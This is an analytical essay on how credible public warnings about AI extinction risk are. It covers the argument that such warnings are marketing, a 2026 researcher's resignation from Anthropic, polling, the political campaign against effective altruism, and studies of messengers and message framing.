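People normally find an admission more believable than a boast, because the speaker seems to lose by it. A chief executive who says his product might end humanity appears to be making a damaging admission, but he isn't if the warning serves his interests. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 per cent, and that Amodei has said there is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". She adds that critics have often dismissed such predictions as attempts to advertise the technology, to present the speakers as its best stewards or to bring about regulation that suits the leading companies.

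The marketing version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that the company's products are extremely capable.
2. Customers and investors pay more for products they think extremely capable.
3. Executives would therefore issue the warning whether or not they believed it.
4. So the warning is no evidence of danger.

The first premise is plausible. The second probably holds better for investors than for customers, since a warning can make a product seem both more powerful and less safe to buy. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, about half the customers of a company selling software to medical-device makers raised anxieties about AI, and that executives elsewhere wondered whether their employees' fears would slow AI adoption.

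Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Having a motive to say something does not show that a person would say it whether or not it was true. Surgeons profit from recommending operations, but many of those operations are necessary. The conclusion follows in full only if the executives would be equally likely to warn whether AI was dangerous or safe (a likelihood ratio of 1). If they are only somewhat too eager to warn, their warnings are still weak evidence.

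Even if critics could show that executives' warnings about AI are no evidence of danger, a listener would only be back to the view she held before hearing the warnings. Critics sometimes go further and treat the executives' bad motives as a reason to think AI is safe, which would make sense only if executives warned less often when the danger was real than when it wasn't.

The regulation version of the argument has a different second premise, that leading companies gain from government safety rules because they can afford to comply more easily than small companies can. Whether this is true depends on the rule. A licence with expensive paperwork might well protect the leaders. But the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would halt the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligent systems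 (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The companies closest to building such systems would lose the most from it. So a listener can learn something about an executive's motive from the rule he supports.

Defenders of the warnings reply that some speakers lose something by giving them, and that others have nothing to sell. The table applies the earlier arithmetic to these replies, again with invented figures and a listener who starts at 10 per cent.

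| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive warns and keeps building | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| A company pauses or gives up something valuable, citing safety | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| One particular employee resigns with a warning | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 | 25% |
| At least one of 1,000 such employees does so | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 14% |
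| An informed scientist with no stake warns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |

A company that stops work loses time to its rivals, so it is less likely to be putting on a show than a company that only talks. Stopping isn't stronger evidence of sincerity because companies also delay plans for commercial reasons and may prefer to cite safety. According to *Politico*, a Russian news report from Kommersant, Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026 on safety grounds. An outsider can't tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to list. Calling for everyone to slow down, as Amodei did that month, puts a company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. A general slowdown could even benefit a company that is ahead, and Kommersant notes that American competition law might prevent the leading companies from agreeing to one.

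Resignations are harder to explain as marketing, because someone who resigns no longer earns a salary from the product. But a listener usually hears about whichever employee happened to resign, and a large workforce will contain a few people who would leave in alarm whatever the facts. This is why the likelihood ratio falls from 3 for a particular employee to 1.5 for at least one employee out of 1,000. The number of resignations is more informative. On the same assumptions, exactly five would have a ratio of about 33, but only if the five employees decided independently. Signing a petition takes less sacrifice than resigning, but far more employees may do it. Ghaffary reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for some mechanism to slow development.

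The argument that warnings about AI are marketing applies least well to people who have never sold AI. Marketing may explain why executives repeat these warnings, but it doesn't explain where they came from. Norbert Wiener warned about machines in 1960, and Nick Bostrom wrote about the paperclip machine in 2003, long before today's chatbots were on the market.

People outside the companies can still depend on someone who cares what they say. Many AI safety researchers live on grants from donors who think the danger is real, and a donor need not tell them what to write in order to affect what the public hears. Suppose a foundation funds 100 researchers and picks only those who are already worried. All 100 will warn the public, and they will do so whether the danger is real or not, because the foundation could have found 100 worried researchers in either case. Each may be sincere and competent,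 yet their unanimity tells a listener only how the foundation chose them. An AI company that hires only optimists produces equally worthless agreement. In both cases the listener does better to look at the researchers' evidence, or to ask people whom neither side selected. (Some critics also claim that effective altruists coordinate the warnings, which is a charge against a community rather than its funders.)

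### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety.

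International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes at length from the researcher's posts about Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers at the AI companies to "call for different conditions", and suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

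Coxon also rejected the argument that the warnings are marketing, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible, and express more fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate their leaders' fears rather than exaggerate them.

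Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that the endorsement by serving staff was new. The endorsement is also odd as advertising, because a company that markets itself on safety gains little when its head of alignment research says it does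 not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

The posts spread quickly. Ghaffary reports that X had counted more than 100 million views by 11 September, and that Sanders, the singer Sheryl Crow and people in the industry reacted. Coxon appeared on CNN. According to Hindustan Times, two parents at a school hockey match asked the congressman Josh Gottheimer what was going on, and a pastor in Miami took questions about AI at a Bible study. Nate Soares of MIRI told the paper's reporters that the message "never broke containment until now", though he had been making the same claim for years.

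The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times called the belief that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. This description is compatible with the survey in which half of AI researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5 per cent chance, because researchers can take a danger seriously without believing it will happen.

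Hall's suspicion doesn't fit Coxon's finances well. Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had typically stayed for years and kept their shares. Coxon still owned part of OpenAI, but he had publicly called the company irresponsible and raised the possibility of a ban that would hurt it. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. The suspicion is more reasonable for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for a company about to sell shares.

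Coxon's posts claim that people he worked with were afraid and that AI really could kill everyone. He was better placed to judge the first claim, because he could observe his colleagues, and Hubinger and Marks then confirmed it from their own experience. Their views on the second claim don't count as three separate assessments, because the three had shared an employer and probably heard many of the same arguments. Marks's remark about seniority is also ambiguous, as senior staff may worry more because they have seen more, or because Anthropic attracts and promotes people who worry. Coxon also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was warning about where the race was going, which outsiders can also judge.

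### What the polls show about its effect

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times that autumn, but the earliest results can't be the public's response to Coxon. The day after he resigned, the polling firm Data for Progress reported that 68 per cent of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before anyone had read his posts.

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, when the story was at its height. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, 63 per cent in all. The total was 61 per cent on the right and 72 per cent on the left. Eleven months earlier, 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults in a YouGov survey had thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity,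 according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The ten-point difference does not measure a change in opinion, because the two polls worded their answers differently. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of destruction could reasonably call it a moderate risk in one poll and unlikely in the other.

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it asked the same question before and after. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)), and in September 53 per cent did. The September sample was 1,202, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*). If the March sample was about as large, a change of less than roughly four points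 could be due to chance. General opinion of AI therefore did not worsen much, but a warning about extinction could frighten people without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives.

Even a clear change would have had several possible causes. Between March and the end of September, Americans also heard about the Hugging Face break-in, the Sanders and Casar bill, and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In early October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 per cent held that opinion, but nobody can say how many of them would have held it if Coxon had kept his job.

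Researchers could still learn from his case by showing his posts to people who have never heard of him. A random half would also read that he left two months before he would have received shares. Both versions would be true, and any difference in how much the two groups believed his warning would measure the effect of knowing about his sacrifice.

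## Community membership and shared identity

A listener who learns that a speaker is an effective altruist may react differently to her warning, even if her wording, credentials and employer stay the same. He may also trust her more if he learns that she votes the way he does or goes to his church.

The evidence on how much it hurts a speaker to be known as an effective altruist, a rationalist or a "doomer" (a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster) comes from surveys about names and from a political campaign. Experiments provide better evidence on speakers who resemble their audience, but the best-known ones were about vaccines and climate change.

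### How people rate the names

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot surveys to find out which names and descriptions of effective altruism's causes people like. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas, including effective altruism itself, "existential risk reduction" and "longtermism", the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority. They were randomly assigned to see only the names (690 people), only short descriptions (696) or both (710).

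Longtermism did badly in all three groups. It was the idea people most often chose as their least favourite and least often chose as their favourite. People who saw only the description also rated it low, so a new name would probably not help much. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in every group, and when names were shown without a description, it came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". Most of the other names scored lower alone than with a description, mainly because more people answered neutrally. They probably didn't know what the names meant.

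In another of the surveys, about 1,200 British adults saw both the name and the description of each idea. Their ratings fell into three rough levels:

- AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular.
- Effective altruism, effective giving and action on climate change were slightly less popular.
- Longtermism was far behind. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70 per cent of people would choose effective giving over it.

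Longtermists put much of their effort into AI safety and pandemics, and the British public seems to like these causes much better than longtermist philosophy. A researcher will probably be received more warmly if she says she works on AI safety than if she calls herself a longtermist. But the respondents rated ideas rather than speakers, and none of them read a warning. Someone can approve of AI safety as a cause and still not believe a particular claim about it.

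The remaining survey asked about 1,400 Americans how much they would like a movement that promoted various causes. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. Rethink Priorities found no gap for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned the destruction of humanity, so such language doesn't always put people off.

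Before publishing its survey results, Rethink Priorities let users of Manifold, a site for betting on future events, predict six of them. The bettors were wrong on four. For example, they expected the British to prefer the name "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction", and "effective giving" to "AI safety". Six overlapping questions are a small test, but they give reason to distrust anyone's intuition about which names the public will like. The surveys were only large enough to detect fairly big differences.

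### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous effective altruist until 2022, said he had gone into finance to make money to give away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Writers on EA generally agree that this hurt the movement. Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of EA, says in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that public perception of EA worsened. Khaleej Times reports that EA had grown steadily until 2022 and was then badly damaged, and Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, describes a hard blow to its reputation. None of them cites survey figures. Donors, journalists and officials who had heard of EA may well have thought less of it afterward, but most of the public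 may never have connected it with FTX.

Rethink Priorities' British survey gives a rough check on whether FTX turned people against effective altruism. Its answers were weighted by how people had voted in the 2024 general election, so the interviews took place at least nineteen months after the collapse and after the sentencing. Respondents still rated effective altruism about as highly as action on climate change, so FTX evidently had not made the idea repellent to them. But they had just read a favourable description of it, and FTX was a bigger story in America. The survey also can't show how much the ratings fell, because that would require answers to the same question from before November 2022.

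A researcher could still measure how much the association with Bankman-Fried hurts effective altruists' credibility today. She would ask a random half of a sample to read a short, accurate account of his ties to EA, and then ask everyone to judge the same warning from an effective altruist.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was already attacking EA in November 2025. Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he claimed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent about $1 billion turning Americans against AI. That month, the Washington Examiner published investigations into an EA-linked nonprofit that placed fellows in government offices and a journalism fellowship funded by technology donors.

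The attacks became a campaign in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and that Trump called the danger a hoax. According to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), the administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy.

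Friendly media outlets joined in. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) recounts that the *New York Post* ran a story on the links between EA and people who wanted a slowdown, and called the movement a "wacky cult". The *Daily Caller* used the phrase "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, counted Coxon, Amodei and everyone else who wanted to slow AI down as "doomers", and claimed they were posing as neutral experts to control the technology.

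In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism (EA) began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, although AFP called it a White House memo. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of caring more about machines that might be conscious than about Americans. It claims that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, helped build the movement's network, and it calls his family's ties to EA "the Anthropic knot". His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. The memo also lists abortion and veganism, but does not tie either to Amodei.

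Very little of this is about AI. Concern for shrimp welfare may affect whether a conservative reader thinks the person giving the warning shares his values, even though it has no bearing on whether a company can control its systems. Walter and colleagues counted seeming to share people's values as part of credibility when they surveyed Americans about scientists.

Critics on the left dislike EA for other reasons. The New Republic argues that EA's reasoning gives the very rich a moral excuse for accumulating money and power, and that effective altruists defer too readily to a self-chosen elite. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. An effective altruist who tried to please conservatives by sounding more patriotic, or progressives by criticising billionaires, would therefore answer only one side's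 objections.

The effective altruism movement has no leader to reply for it. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them better (Khaleej Times). Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought having no spokesperson was good, but conceded that the story sometimes goes untold as a result. Peter Singer replied in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, where he says he first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends, more than $2.6 billion so far, will save over 340,000 lives.

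If that estimate is roughly right, it is good evidence against the charge that effective altruists don't care about people. It doesn't show that they are right about AI, since kind people can misjudge a technology.

### What the campaign changed

The clearest effects were in Washington. Trump's allies argued that AI companies should be audited by large consulting firms rather than by the San Francisco nonprofits they had worked with for years. Sacks said METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In early October Trump appointed both Sacks and Michael to a new government task force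 on AI.

Months before the campaign began, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Anthropic's Amodei and Trump because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Part of the damage may come from how a speaker seems in person or from his politics, rather than from the name of any movement.

Any effect on the public is harder to see. As the campaign was starting, 63 per cent of Americans in the polls already described saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks into it, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differed, so the increase means little, but concern clearly hadn't collapsed. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI rules, argued in October that the public was still on his side.

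These polls asked about AI, not effective altruism (EA). A voter could decide that EA is a cult and remain just as worried about AI. The national totals could also hide a partisan split, if Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried. To detect either, a pollster would have to ask the same questions about EA and AI before and after, and report the answers by party.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of partisan bias made ChatGPT up to 28 per cent less persuasive. A Republican voter who takes in the campaign's message and comes to see AI safety researchers as partisan opponents might discount them by a similar amount, though the experiment tested a chatbot's arguments about economics.

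### When it is fair to discount a network

Behind the insults is an argument that many people find reasonable:

1. A small circle of EA donors pays for most of the organisations that warn about AI.
2. So their warnings are not independent of one another.
3. So the fear is manufactured, and people should ignore the warnings.

The first step has some support. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a few donors, with Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving "by far" the largest, as Eva Roytburg reports. The second step follows at least in part, and statistics can show how much it matters. Suppose that *n* equally competent people each estimate a risk, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average from this many people who judged separately:

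effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| People who give an estimate | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Errors identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1 |

Estimates from people who read the same forums and take the same grants could easily have a correlation of 0.3. At that level, a hundred estimates give about as much information as three independent ones, and another nine hundred add almost nothing.

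But the number never falls below one, so the first competent member still deserves as much belief as she would alone. The exception is a group that a donor has selected for its opinions, such as the 100 researchers in the earlier example, whose agreement gives a listener no evidence. The formula also applies only to estimates that a listener takes on trust. If one of the hundred publishes an experiment, other people can repeat it, and her friends and funders don't affect the result.

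The third step therefore fails. Sacks supports it with a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, and he attributes the difference to "propaganda money". But Stanford University's AI Index (2025), reporting the same international figures, puts Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36. Unless EA's donors campaigned equally hard in those countries, something else makes people in rich Western countries wary. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, also told Eva Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the issues the billionaires talk about.

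An investigation by a student newspaper is a good test of what a list of connections can establish. The Stanford Review claims that effective altruists planned a campaign around the Hugging Face break-in, the AI employees' petition and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence is of uneven quality:

- **Shared funders.** Coefficient Giving and other EA-linked funds support several of the groups involved, including Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in with METR. This is a fair reason not to count the groups as separate voices.
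- **Accounts on the EA Forum.** Several of the people named have had one for years. Anyone can open an account, so this shows an interest in EA but little more.
- **Personal relationships.** The investigation mentions former flatmates, a marriage and past romances. These show that people knew each other, not that any of them said anything false.
- **Timing.** The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. He must have arranged it beforehand, but people who go public often do, and it doesn't show that anyone else planned his resignation.

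None of this casts doubt on the break-in, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves. The investigation even concedes that the proposals for a slowdown might reduce existential risk. Even if every connection it describes is real, a reader can't judge whether the proposals are wise from what it reveals about who promoted them.

Dismissing a warning about AI because of the speaker's network can also be circular. People who become convinced that AI could be catastrophic tend to look for others who agree, go to their conferences and apply for their grants. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an EA conference in New York, told AFP that the movement's interest in AI had at first put him off, and that he had been "totally wrong about it". If everyone who is persuaded joins the network, and critics dismiss everyone in it, then the fact that good evidence persuaded someone can never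 count in the warning's favour.

The most serious complaint against the network is about honesty. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt collects old forum posts in which prominent members advised one another to talk about global poverty in public and save AI risk for committed supporters. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Some members objected at the time, and a 2019 guide for EA groups warned that mentioning only the less controversial causes might mislead people.

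These posts give a listener reason to suspect that an effective altruist might choose her public message strategically. But the writers were hiding a real worry about AI at a time when voicing it would have lost them support, so the posts are evidence that the worry is sincere rather than invented by members.

The same standards apply to the network's opponents. Sacks is a technology investor, and Jensen Huang, who called the warnings made up, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. Their shared interest is a reason not to treat their reassurances as independent, but it doesn't refute what they say about China or the cost of regulation.

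The word "doomer" makes it easier to dismiss an argument without answering it. It covers both Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going very badly at one in four, and Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone. An argument that extinction is not inevitable would refute Soares's view but not Amodei's estimate.

### Why people trust speakers like themselves

One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect what her friends and colleagues think of her. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people therefore tend to reason, often without noticing, in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. Someone who engages in this identity-protective reasoning looks harder for flaws in evidence that would set her against her group, and finds experts more credible when they seem to share her values.

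Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) tested the second idea in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. The vaccine protects girls against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and Americans were arguing about whether schools should require it. Participants read arguments for and against, which in some groups came from fictional professors. The professors' photographs and book titles suggested that they valued either authority and self-reliance or equality and solidarity.

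People with opposite values disagreed most about the vaccine's risks when each argument came from the professor they expected to make it. When the researchers swapped the professors, so that the traditional-looking one defended the vaccine and the egalitarian one opposed it, the disagreement shrank. All the speakers were professors, so the change can't be due to their credentials.

This doesn't prove that participants were protecting their identities, because it can also be sensible to place more trust in someone who shares your values. That person is more likely to care about the same harms as you and less likely to mislead you about them. Both explanations predict the same answers, but they should make different predictions when people can check the evidence themselves, since people who trusted the speaker for sensible reasons would then need the speaker less.

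Outside the laboratory, climate campaigners have tried speakers matched to their audience. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) reports a month-long field experiment that surveyed 1,600 people in two closely contested congressional districts. The online videos featured a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and a climate scientist who is an evangelical Christian. The campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

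An effect of several points is respectable for advertisements that people see while doing something else. But the experiment compared the videos only with no videos, not with a Democratic senator giving the same message. It therefore shows that the campaign worked, but not how much the speakers' identities contributed. The speakers may also have said different things from the usual climate campaigner.

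Matched speakers may matter less for AI risk than for climate change, because the parties disagree less about AI risk. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* reports a wider political divide over climate researchers than over researchers in any other field. Trump has been trying to link the two subjects. He wrote that the people who predict AI will destroy the world are "the same people" who predicted that climate change would, and he also called climate change a hoax (Mother Jones). If his supporters come to see the two warnings as one, conservatives who worry about AI will have to disagree with their own side to say so, and matched speakers could matter more.

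### Conservatives, clergy and mixed lists

Some AI campaigners already use speakers who share their audience's identity. Humans First, a pro-Trump group, organised a letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. More than 60 of his loyalists signed it, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

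Effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a grassroots front for wealthy interests. The publisher of The Dossier claimed that someone had packaged it to sell regulation to conservatives. A matched speaker can thus lose his advantage if the audience decides that somebody else chose him for the part. The suspicion affects the signatories unequally. Bannon had opposed superintelligent AI in public before, so a conservative who trusts him has little reason to stop because of who organised this letter. A signatory with no earlier record on AI is more open to doubt. (Whether such a group ought to disclose its origins is a question about honesty.)

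Another approach is to gather speakers whom different audiences trust. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 statement, signed this one. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

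Almost any American could find somebody on the list to trust and somebody to dislike, so the names may help with some readers and hurt with others. Their overall effect is unknown. An experimenter could measure it by showing the same text to four random groups, with signatories from the reader's own side, the other side, both or neither. Comparing public support for this statement with support for the 2023 one would not isolate the effect of the names, because a ban is a much stronger demand than a global priority.

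A mixed list of signatories also provides limited evidence. Bannon and Rice are unlikely to have copied each other's politics, so their both signing is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to one party or to EA. But neither is an expert on AI, and both may have relied on Hinton and Bengio, so the list may contain few more independent judgements on the technical question than a shorter list of scientists would.

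Clergy can reach people who distrust both scientists and politicians. The Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as posing similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. This warning differs from one about extinction. If Catholics find him more persuasive than Yudkowsky, the reason may be what he warns about as well as who he is. A fair comparison would need a priest and a computer scientist who both sincerely hold the same view and express it in the same words.

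### Whether the usual messengers are too alike

People who warn about AI tend to come from similar backgrounds. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP that effective altruism's reliance on numbers attracts engineers, software developers and entrepreneurs more than humanities graduates (The Standard). Some members of the movement worry that because the public mostly sees nerdy white men talking about AI risk, everyone else concludes it isn't a concern for people like them.

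In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more supportive than men of regulation and of a pause in AI development, and more inclined to expect harm from AI. So the usual speakers have evidently not convinced women that the subject is irrelevant to them, an effect that should make women less worried than men if it were strong.

A weaker version of the idea could still be true. Suppose that 65 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men would support a pause if the speakers were a mixed group, and that hearing mostly from men lowers women's support by 5 points. Women would still be more supportive than men, by 60 per cent to 50, and a survey would not reveal the loss. This is plausible because women were also about as sympathetic as men, or slightly more so, to nearly every other cause in the American survey of moderate and controversial descriptions. Something other than the speakers on AI may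 be keeping their support up.

A shortage of conservative speakers might matter more than a shortage of women, since all the causes in that survey, including AI safety, appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans. But Republicans may like such causes less no matter who presents them. To test which explanation is right, researchers could recruit men and women from both parties who share one view of AI risk, have each record the same short warning, and assign the recordings to listeners at random.

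## Which dangers a message emphasises

Campaigners who cannot interest an audience in AI risk often "reframe" it, either by rewording the same claim (a wording frame) or by choosing which true claims to put first (an emphasis frame), which changes the content. For example, a speaker might have been telling people, "There is a 10 per cent chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI before 2100." Switching to "There's a one in ten chance that we'll lose control of AI for good before 2100" would change only the wording, while switching to "AI could wipe out the jobs in which young people start their careers" would change which danger she is describing.

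Two statements make the same claim if nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other, as with "10 per cent" and "one in ten". Warnings about job losses and about losing control of AI make different claims, since an economist might well expect AI to destroy millions of jobs but never to escape human control.

The difference is easy to miss because both dangers count as AI risk. If the audience nods at the sentence about jobs, the speaker may think she has found a better way to explain loss of control, when she has stopped mentioning it. The Engagious dial tests are hard to interpret partly because the second script raised somewhat different dangers from the first.

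### A ranking of eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations published *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in November 2025. Its subtitle uses the word "reframing", but the paper compares six different dangers. It argues that warnings about existential risk do not get the public to act, and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to daily life.

Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the ones that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

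Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Suppose ten people each answer one question with the same four messages:

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

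The scores add up to zero because every question produces one best choice and one worst, so some message has to come last, however good they all are. These ten people would give the same answers whether every message would get them to sign a petition or none would. Extinction, the message with the lowest score, might even get the only signature, if the one person who chose it as best is also the only one of the ten who ever signs petitions.

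In Seismic's survey, messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last, below inequality and mental health. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but its own breakdown puts the theme fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence can make a large difference to a theme's score. One message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality greatly lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it.

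Seismic offers three psychological reasons why extinction does badly as a message. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that affect them personally. Seismic acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI, and some of its results fit them poorly. For example, weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

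The personal-relevance explanation has a similar problem. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though most are retired and their children are adults. Later polls also suggest that people worry about jobs largely on behalf of others. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

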